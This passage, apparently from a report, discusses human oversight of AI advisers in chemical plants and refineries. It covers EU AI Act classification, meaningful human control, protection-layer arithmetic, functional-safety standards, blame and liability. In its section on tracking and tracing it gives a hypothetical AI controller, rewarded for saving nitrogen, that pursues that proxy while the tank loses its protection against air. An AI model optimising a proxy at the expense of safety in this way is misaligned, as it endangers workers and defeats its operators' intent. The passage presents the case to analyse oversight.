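The European Commission has not yet published its own guidance on these requirements. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), it addresses which systems are high-risk and promises further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. In the meantime, AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, has issued a guideline on Article 14.

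### Which plant systems are high-risk?

The EXPLAIN Project presents the Act's transparency and oversight requirements as directly relevant to safety-related industrial uses, which may be too broad a claim for much control room software. A system can be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, or Annex I, which lists product safety laws.

Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure. As the Austrian regulator RTR summarises it, this means critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not name oil refining or chemicals. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out three conditions from the Commission's draft guidelines, all of which must hold:

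1. The provider intends the AI system as a safety component.
2. Its use concerns the management and operation of one of the named kinds of infrastructure.
3. The deployer is a "critical entity", a status that national authorities assign under a separate directive.

That directive lists oil refining, so a refinery may well be a critical entity, but it would still fail the second condition. In a law firm's article on Mondaq, critical infrastructure covers the whole energy chain, from upstream operations to retail. The Commission's narrower reading fits the Act better, because Annex III names particular kinds of supply rather than energy in general.

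Gas plants are harder to classify. A plant that cleans natural gas for the public network arguably takes part in the supply of gas, and its operator could be a critical entity. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't settle this, because the only gas example is a pipeline maintenance tool, which the Commission considers outside the high-risk class. A chemical site that sells heat to a town raises a similar question for its boilers, though not for its reactors.

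Even within the named sectors, much decision support may not count as high-risk. According to Recital 55 of the Act, safety components directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety. The Commission's draft counts software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown. It excludes software that warns the grid's control centre of a coming outage, on the ground that this only adds to the operator's options. The two are hard to tell apart, because an operator may depend on a warning to decide on a shutdown, and a missed warning could then matter as much as a wrong recommendation.

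The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with another part of the draft. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that human involvement does not in itself keep a system out of the high-risk class, since the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### The route through product law

Annex I is the more likely route to high-risk classification for AI in a refinery or chemical plant. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. Regulated products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The draft's examples of safety components include AI that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown, and AI that predicts runaway pressure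 and triggers protective measures. The Act can also apply to AI that a supplier adds later as an update or a remote service.

It is less clear whether an optimiser is a safety component. Under the definition in the original Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The Commission's example of the second case is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, AI that saves steam on the column could be a safety component if its failure could overpressure the vessel.

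In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals describe the old definition as too unclear and narrow the idea of a safety function to exclude systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or automation. The Commission wrote its draft guidelines before this change, so their examples need rechecking. The recital does not rule out that a dangerous failure of these systems may still matter, so a supplier would be unwise to rely on the label "optimiser" alone.

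The same regulation treats machinery differently from other products. According to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the high-risk requirements for machinery will now apply through the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of directly through the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that the Commission must write those requirements into machinery law and that they are intended to apply from 2 August 2028.

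Applied to systems like those in a process plant, the rules probably work out as follows:

| System at a plant in the EU | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evonik's COMPAS, which recommends settings for separating 1-butene | Probably not high-risk | Annex III does not name chemicals, and the system's stated purpose is efficiency |
| The column's AI adviser | Uncertain | It diagnoses faults, but software on the DCS may not be part of any regulated product |
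| AI that detects gas and orders a shutdown | High-risk if the equipment needs third-party assessment | It has a safety function in equipment for explosive atmospheres |
| AI that predicts runaway pressure and trips a reactor | High-risk on the same condition | It has a safety function in pressure equipment |
| AI that stops a compressor to protect people nearby | Depends on machinery law | The requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation |
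| A forecaster that warns a gas network's control centre | Probably not high-risk | The Commission's draft excludes a similar warning system for electricity |

The main gap in product law is that an adviser like the column's can influence a dangerous decision without being part of any one product. Legislators wrote product law for equipment such as a vessel or a detector, which a manufacturer sells with its components. An operating company may connect an adviser to its DCS years after buying the column, and the adviser may use readings from instruments in several units.

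### When the rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems were to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027. Legal 500 gives 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Both dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

Systems that are on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This test applies to each type and model, so later copies of an old model may also fall outside the Act. A plant could run an advisory system from 2027 for many years without any duty under Article 14. Process models need retraining as equipment ages, so it may become important whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

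The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final guidelines. The Commission had not adopted them by 20 November.

### Safety law without an AI category

Older safety law applies however the software is classified. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires companies that hold large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. If a refinery relies on an AI adviser to prevent an overflow, the adviser is part of those measures even if the AI Act does not cover it.

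Norway's offshore rules likewise begin with the workplace. Johnsen and Park describe the "see-to responsibility" enforced by the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, under which operating companies must take an active part in safety, including in their contractors' work. With AI, a supplier may host the model and update it remotely. On a sensible reading, the operating company would have to check how a new version affected the operators' work rather than rely on the supplier's word.

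In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which the Health and Safety Executive enforces in most industries, requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever technology they use. Nuclear site licences are stricter and require licensees to justify modifications that may affect safety before making them. Licensees would therefore need to justify introducing an AI advisory system that influenced a safety-related task.

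These regimes reach more plants than Article 14 does, but they are less specific. An inspector can ask an employer why operators approve 40 recommendations an hour, but the 1974 Act does not mention automation bias or the authority to override. A specific rule is not enough either, as the poor results of Norway's offshore alarm audit show.

### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it has been used since about 2010. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a general definition with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its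 design or use must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

An AI controller could be used to save nitrogen on the methanol tank, where keeping air out matters far more than the saving. If engineers reward the controller for low nitrogen use but forget to penalise low pressure, it may keep saving nitrogen while the tank loses its protection against air. The controller then fails the tracking condition, even if an operator watches it all day. The tracing condition fails if the operator has only learned which button to press, the supplier's engineers have never studied the tank, and no one else understands how the controller and the tank work together.

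Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual actions. A simple safety trip can satisfy both, because engineers who understand the hazard have built their reasons into it. The system whose operator handles 40 approvals an hour may satisfy neither, even though a person agrees to everything it does. The main strength of the account is that approval alone does not count as control.

The account is less helpful to someone who has to run a plant. When the production manager's reasons conflict with the operator's, it does not by itself determine which a controller should respond to. The wrong person can also easily satisfy the tracing condition. An engineer at the supplier may understand the controller perfectly and accept responsibility for it, yet be unavailable when the nitrogen valve sticks. Tracing alone also can't determine who should be legally liable.

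### An industrial definition

Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control as the ability of a system of humans, technology and organisation to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of human abilities. Their definition leaves out the moral reasons that philosophers include and focuses on what a person can do under working conditions.

They pursue this through design, operation and learning from incidents. In design they use the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures from most to least effective: removing the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls such as alarms and displays, procedures and training, and protective equipment. A rule that an operator must approve the AI's advice is mostly a procedure, so it belongs near the bottom. An interlock like the one deleted at Toledo would rank higher.

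Johnsen and Park claim that meaningful human control is more useful than human oversight because it ensures that companies design their systems, technology and organisation to keep people in control. This is partly true by definition, since a system under meaningful human control is controllable, but adopting the term as a goal does not make a system controllable. They compare their concept with a narrow version of oversight, the ability to monitor and intervene, whereas Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act also cover interface design, training, authority and support.

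The claim is stronger when applied to accidents. Article 14 would not have applied at Toledo, because the CSB's account involves no AI. Johnsen and Park's approach covers the alarm flood, the poor handover between shifts and the failure to learn from the 2019 near miss. It would also lead a company to ask whether operators should make critical decisions at night, when people are less alert. An AI adviser in that control room would have been subject to all these problems, and a good stop button would not have solved any of them.

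Yokkaichi is a counterexample because the operators there were unsure whether they were allowed to stop the AI, a problem that the word "authority" in Article 26 addresses. Johnsen and Park offer eleven questions for investigating how well a plant supported human control, but none is directly about who may switch the system off. The law is narrower than their concept and less useful for finding out why a plant is hard to control, but it is better for establishing who may act.

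### Can anyone audit it?

One objection is that the concept is too broad for an auditor to test. Poor lighting, tired staff, a bad alarm limit and a vague contract all reduce human control. The definition has no threshold at which control becomes meaningful, so one auditor could pass a plant that another would fail.

The eleven questions are a partial answer. They cover whether the company has analysed safety-critical tasks, assessed workload, managed changes properly and tested the system with users in abnormal situations. Johnsen and Park plan to build the key issues into CRIOP, an existing method for checking control rooms. But a company can answer yes to most of the questions even if it did the work badly. The questions are based on literature, case studies and expert interviews, and the paper does not test whether plants with better answers have fewer accidents.

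An auditor can make the questions harder to satisfy on paper by asking for results:

| Topic | An answer that proves little | A result the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| User testing | Operators tried the adviser and liked it | The share of false diagnoses they rejected in the simulator |
| Workload | The monthly average is acceptable | Alarms and AI messages per operator in the busiest 10 minutes |
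| Management of change | An engineer signed the form for the new model | Results of the wrong-advice tests, repeated with the new version |
| Authority to stop the AI | The manual describes a stop button | The time the board operator needs to stop it and regain control, without calling anyone |

Such tests cover only the hazards that the auditor selects, so a plant could pass them and still lack control in a situation nobody tried. The broad definition remains useful for choosing which situations to test. For the column, an auditor might start with a cooling failure at 3 a.m., during an alarm flood, with a new version of the model and the supervisor at another unit. If the slowest crew needs 12 minutes to reduce the steam and control the pressure, and the safety system trips after 10, the company should not count those operators as a protection layer.

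## Who is responsible when operator and AI share a decision

Suppose the cooling pump on the distillation column weakens, the AI adviser misdiagnoses the fault as trapped air, and the board operator accepts its advice to open the vent. Solvent vapour escapes, catches fire and burns a field operator. The log records one human action, the click that opened the vent. It doesn't record who chose the training data, who approved the model or who decided to run the console with one person, although any of these decisions may have contributed more to the accident than the click.

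### Four kinds of responsibility

Being "responsible" for a task can mean performing it, having the authority to decide whether and how to do it, being accountable for it, or being legally liable for it. Someone who is accountable has to explain and justify the result to a manager or an inspector, while a person or company that is legally liable has to pay compensation or a penalty.

On a well-run site these often fall to different people. The board operator moves the valve and may refuse the adviser's recommendation, the plant manager explains an accident to the inspector, and the company pays. Three cases at the column show how they separate when an AI system is involved:

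| | Operator accepts a wrong recommendation | Operator rejects a right one | Operator never sees a suppressed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | He opens the vent because the adviser blames trapped air | He suspects the gauge and leaves the steam on, but the cooling really has failed | Software files the pressure alarm under an earlier fault |
| Who performs it | The operator | The operator | The software |
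| Who has authority | The operator, if he has time to check and is free to refuse | The operator | The engineer who approved the suppression rule |
| Who should account for it | The operator for his check, and the engineer who approved the model for its errors | The operator, for his reasons at the time | The engineer, and the manager who let the rule cover a critical alarm |
| Who may be liable | The company, and perhaps the supplier | Usually the company | The company, and perhaps the supplier |

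If managers discipline operators for rejecting good advice from the AI but never for accepting bad advice, operators can best protect themselves by accepting everything. Their approval then no longer protects the plant. Managers should therefore judge a rejection by the readings on the operator's screen at the time, not by what an investigation later found.

European aviation law has a rule called just culture, which Johnsen and Park recommend to other industries. It bars companies from punishing front-line staff for actions that match their experience and training, but doesn't protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The rule would protect an operator who rejected an AI's good advice because two gauges disagreed, but probably not one who switched off the AI's warnings to watch a film.

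The third case is the clearest. On paper, the operator had full authority over the column, but he could not respond to an alarm that the software had hidden.

### How safety engineers count the operator

Engineers have their own way of relying on a person, which involves no blame. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply by the probability that each protection layer fails:

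accidents per year = initiating events per year × P(first layer fails) × P(second layer fails) × …

Suppose the column's steam controller fails and adds too much steam 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A pressure alarm with its own transmitter tells the operator to close a separate steam valve, and he fails to do so in time 1 time in 10. The safety instrumented system then fails to cut off the steam 1 time in 100. The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. The table shows what happens if one of the numbers is wrong:

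| Situation | Initiating events a year | Operator fails | Safety system fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The operator layer is lost | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The safety system is no better than 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| An AI optimiser doubles the initiating events | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

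Losing the operator as a layer of protection makes accidents ten times as frequent, although nothing on the column has changed. An alarm flood can cause this loss, and so can an AI adviser whose advice the operator has stopped checking.

The three starting values agree with British guidance. HSE's *Control systems* lets companies claim a rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system. That is about 0.088 a year, close to the 0.1 in the example. HSE takes a 1 in 10 chance of failure as typical for an operator in a well-designed system, and 1 in 100 as the best achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

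After a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005, British regulators and companies wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. It lets a company claim that an operator's response to an alarm on the ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most. The company may claim more for a safety system only if the system meets IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems. A company that claims a failure rate of 1 in 100 therefore has to justify it by how it designed, tested and maintained the system.

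The 0.0001 covers only one cause. The guidance requires engineers to add up all the initiating events, so if two other causes were as frequent and had the same protection, the total would be 0.0003.

The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) defends crediting a person who fails one time in ten, because instruments fail too and a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. This is a good reason to keep operators in the system, but not to overestimate their reliability. When HSE reviewed early analyses of fuel tanks after Buncefield, it found overly optimistic estimates of human error, double counting of human tasks and no allowance for common-cause failures.

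### Why an adviser on the same sensors is not another layer

A company might want to count its AI adviser as another layer of protection that fails 1 time in 10. The column's calculated accident rate would then be 0.00001 a year.

Under the fuel storage guidance, a protection layer must be effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and carry out the action without help from another layer. The adviser does the first two at most. In the simplest form of the analysis, a layer also can't be counted separately if it shares a sensor, a valve or an operator with another layer. The adviser shares a sensor and an operator with the alarm, because it reads the alarm's pressure transmitter and advises the person who answers the alarm.

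Suppose that of the 10 percent of cases in which the operator's response fails, 3 points come from a faulty transmitter and 7 from human error. The adviser can't help with the 3, because it reads the same transmitter. Even if it prevented every human error, the response would still fail 3 percent of the time, and the column would have 0.00003 accidents a year, three times the claimed figure. If it prevented half the human errors, there would be 0.000065 accidents a year. When the transmitter is faulty, the alarm also stays silent while the adviser reports normal pressure, and an operator could easily take these as two separate confirmations.

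The guidance covers an older kind of software assistant, which warns when a tank is nearly full or its gauge seems stuck. Engineers may count such aids when they assess the operator's reliability, but not as a protection layer. They must also check for operators who have come to wait for the aid before acting, a concern that applies at least as much to AI.

An adviser can therefore improve the operator layer, but it can also make it worse. Suppose that good advice halves the operator's failure rate from 10 to 5 percent, and that he follows wrong advice 74 percent of the time, as the Berlin students did in 2008. If the adviser is wrong in a share x of real upsets, he fails in

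(1 − x) × 0.05 + x × 0.74

of them. This exceeds the original 10 percent once x is above about 7 percent. An adviser that is wrong once in 200 recommendations overall can still be wrong once in 10 during start-ups, as in the earlier example, and at that rate it would make the operator less reliable.

A company that claims a risk reduction of more than a factor of 10 for an alarm takes on much stricter duties. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses then form a safety instrumented system. HSE's guidance on control systems also recommends that a safety-related alarm be independent of the control system and stay on view for as long as it is active. Software that hides such an alarm disables part of the safety function. The conference paper *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* covers how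 nuisance alarms and alarm floods affect the risk reduction that can be claimed.

### AI in the functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the engineering of functions that must work when a hazard arises, such as a steam cut-off. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 derives from it. Engineers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels. For functions that rarely have to act, the lowest level covers those that fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times they are needed.

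The established standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it. ISO and IEC acknowledge this in a technical report, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by how close it is to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | Cuts off the steam |
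| A2 | Part of the safety system, without deciding | Checks the system's transmitters for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | Helps engineers write the shutdown logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser that makes the steam cut-off act more often |
| D | Outside, and unable to affect it | Drafts the shift report on a separate computer |

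A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop class I technology with existing standards and class II with additional methods. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for class III, so the report offers no accepted route for it at any level from A1 to C.

The column's adviser probably belongs at level C, because it affects how well the operator responds to the alarm. If the company claimed more than a factor of 10 for that response, the adviser would arguably move into level A. At levels A to C, the model may learn only during development. An adviser that kept retraining on operators' dismissals while in service would break this condition, because the model in use would no longer be the one engineers tested.

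The main technical objection to certifying such models like other software is also that they learn. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team can therefore follow every recommended programming technique and still produce a model that behaves dangerously.

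Accuracy can't be compared directly with railway safety limits, because accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and the limits are failures per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, makes this comparison when it says that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy, far below what safety integrity levels demand. For a function that rarely has to act, the lowest level covers success rates of 90 to 99 percent in real emergencies, but it would be difficult to prove that a model achieves them. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails no more than 1 time in 100, engineers would need about 300 emergencies in a row without a failure. At 0.1 emergencies a year, one column would take 3,000 years to have that many, so engineers would have to rely mostly on simulated emergencies.

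The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, available from BSI, applies to class I, and to class II in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the first part's new requirements on AI, human factors and security are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), still lists the third part of TS 22440 as a committee draft. Until these documents are final, a company that puts machine learning in a safety function has to make most of the safety argument itself.

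### The moral crumple zone

A layer calculation treats the operator as one fallible component among several, but people looking for someone to blame after an accident often do not. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human. Her argument can be set out in steps:

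1. Automation takes over much of the control, while a person remains formally in charge.
2. When the system fails, this person has limited knowledge of what it is doing and limited power over it.
3. Reporters and the public notice the last human action more readily than earlier decisions about design, maintenance and staffing.
4. They therefore hold the operator responsible for more than he controlled.
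5. The people who made the earlier decisions escape attention.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. They could not read the water level in the steam generator tank directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days before, and no control room indicator was linked to those valves. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

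Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse. Her evidence is strongest for the third and fourth steps, because headlines record whom the press blamed. But she chose well-known cases, so they can't show how often this happens. Who gets blamed also depends on who investigates. At Texas City, BP's own report stressed the steps the crew had left out, whereas the CSB looked much further into management and design.

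The opposite mistake is to decide in advance that the design was at fault. Johnsen and Park cite research that found no scientific basis for the common claim that human error causes 80 percent of shipping accidents. Yet they report that one of them and the design expert Don Norman started from the assumption that poor design causes 80 percent of all accidents. In studies they cite, the figure is 40 to 50 percent. Their warning that investigators should not accept "AI error" as a root cause is sounder, because the term explains as little as "human error" does.

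### Is there a responsibility gap?

Elish worries that the wrong person takes the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that, with machines that learn, there may be nobody who deserves it. Applied to the column, this responsibility-gap argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and control it.
2. The adviser's behaviour comes from its training data, so its makers can't fully predict what it will recommend.
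3. The operator can't predict it either, and may have no time to check.
4. The adviser is not a person and can't bear responsibility itself.
5. So when it causes harm, there may be nobody whom others can justly hold responsible.

A company can account for how it selects, tests and maintains an AI model without predicting the model's individual outputs. It already has to do this for transmitters, although nobody can predict which one will fail next month. If nobody knows how often the model is wrong during start-ups, whoever decided to use it without finding out can be asked why.

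The second premise is also weaker in a process plant than in less controlled settings, because engineers can lock the model's version, limit what it may recommend, test it with faulty instruments and prevent it from operating the vent. Each of these decisions can be traced to a particular person and date.

Companies can therefore assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, according to what each party controls. The vendor controls the training and knows the test results. The integrator, which connects the adviser to the DCS, controls which instruments it reads and what happens when one fails. The employer controls staffing, training, alarm limits and the decision to use the adviser. The operator controls only the response, within the limits of the time and information the others have left him.

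This reply addresses accountability and liability, but only partly addresses blame. If everyone worked carefully and the AI adviser still failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same is true when a gauge fails because of a hidden crack, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

A bigger danger is giving operators more responsibility than they have control. A contract might state that the operator "remains responsible for all decisions". That would formally close the responsibility gap, but it would also create a moral crumple zone, where the operator takes the blame for failures they had little control over. This is especially true for an operator who has to approve 40 recommendations an hour.

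### The employer and its contractors

Safety law places the main duties on the company that runs the plant, and buying an AI system doesn't transfer them to the supplier. Under the Seveso III Directive, the company must be able to prove to the authorities that it has taken the necessary measures against major accidents. In the United States, the process safety management standard requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to train affected workers before the changed process starts up. A new version of a model that advises on a vent very likely counts as a change of technology.

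Companies that credit operators as a protection layer need more evidence of their performance than a training certificate. The fuel storage guidance requires companies to keep demonstrating people's performance against defined criteria, including through observed practical tests, and to keep the records. A test for the column's operators could simulate a cooling failure in which the AI gives wrong advice, and measure the time from the alarm until they reduce the steam.

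At Buncefield, several companies shared these duties badly. According to an analysis by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, the site's legal operator had no operations staff, and Total ran the depot. The firm that installed and maintained the overfill device did not understand that the device's design was unsuitable as independent protection. Government inspectors did not recognise the lack of control over operations as a significant risk. A plant with an outside AI supplier, a separate integrator and contract operators could easily end up with the same arrangement.

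Norway's "see-to" duty over contractors' safety is meant to prevent this. Johnsen and Park cite advice from the oil producers' association IOGP that operating companies and contractors should visit sites together and challenge how well the safeguards work. Visiting an AI supplier's site would reveal little unless someone also examined the test results and asked how the supplier detects model drift. Johnsen and Park list model drift among the traps that lead people into error, and they also warn that many small changes can gradually make a job harder. Each update to the AI adviser might be harmless alone, but ten updates could together turn the operator's work into a different job, and no single contractor would be in a position to notice.

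### Liability for defective software

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

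The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not property used exclusively for professional purposes. If wrong advice from the AI leads to an explosion, a neighbour could claim from the AI's manufacturer for burns and a ruined house. The refinery could not claim under the directive for its damaged column and would depend on its contract with the supplier. Since repairs and lost production can cost hundreds of millions, that contract may matter more to the companies than the directive.

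A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, so the supplier could not reduce the neighbour's claim by pointing to the operator's click. But a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault. If the operator who accepted the advice is the victim, the supplier could argue that he should have rejected it. A court would then need to know how much time and evidence he had, and a log that contains only his approval would weaken his case.

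A manufacturer can remain liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it comes from an update, or from the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service can itself count as a manufacturer, so a plant that retrains the adviser on its own data should find out beforehand whether this would apply. National law still mostly governs employees' claims against their employer and claims that depend on proving negligence.

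### Duties for one adviser

For the column's adviser, the company could divide the duties like this before the first day of use:

| Duty | Who performs it | Who has authority | Who accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | The supplier builds the new version, and the integrator installs it | The site's process safety engineer | The plant manager |
| Overriding the advice | The board operator | The board operator | The operator for his reasons, and the operations manager for the time and staff he had |
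| Keeping records | The control engineer | The process safety engineer decides what to keep and for how long | The plant manager |
| Stopping the adviser or the unit | The board operator | The board operator, without asking anyone | The plant manager for the limits and for any lost production |

The supplier can't install a new version remotely. The process safety engineer first repeats the tests with wrong advice and failed instruments, then checks whether the layer calculation still holds. The integrator installs the version on a weekday during steady running and keeps the old one ready. No crew works with it until someone has explained what changed. Replacing a transmitter or altering an alarm limit triggers the same review, because either can make an unchanged model wrong.

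Operators can refuse the AI's advice with one click, the same as accepting it, and give their reasons after the upset is over. Each month, an engineer who has no say in their pay or promotion reviews a sample of both refusals and acceptances. Without the acceptances, the engineer would never find wrong advice that was accepted but happened to do no harm.

The records contain the instrument readings, the advice, the model version, what was on the screen, which alarms the software had hidden, and what the operator did. The AI Act requires records from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, reproduces the post-Buncefield advice to keep records for at least a year. The company keeps them for five years so that they cover several start-ups. Nobody may delete anything connected with an incident while an investigation is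 open.

The board operator may stop the AI adviser or the column whenever he thinks it necessary, but at Toledo a general right to stop unsafe work was not enough. The company therefore also sets a fixed limit. The operator must shut off the steam if the pressure reaches 2.1 bar, whatever the adviser recommends. The pressure reaches that limit six minutes after the alarm and four minutes before the automatic trip. The operator needs one minute to act and the pressure takes two to respond, which leaves one minute to spare. If the stop proves unnecessary, the plant manager accounts for the lost production because he set the limit.
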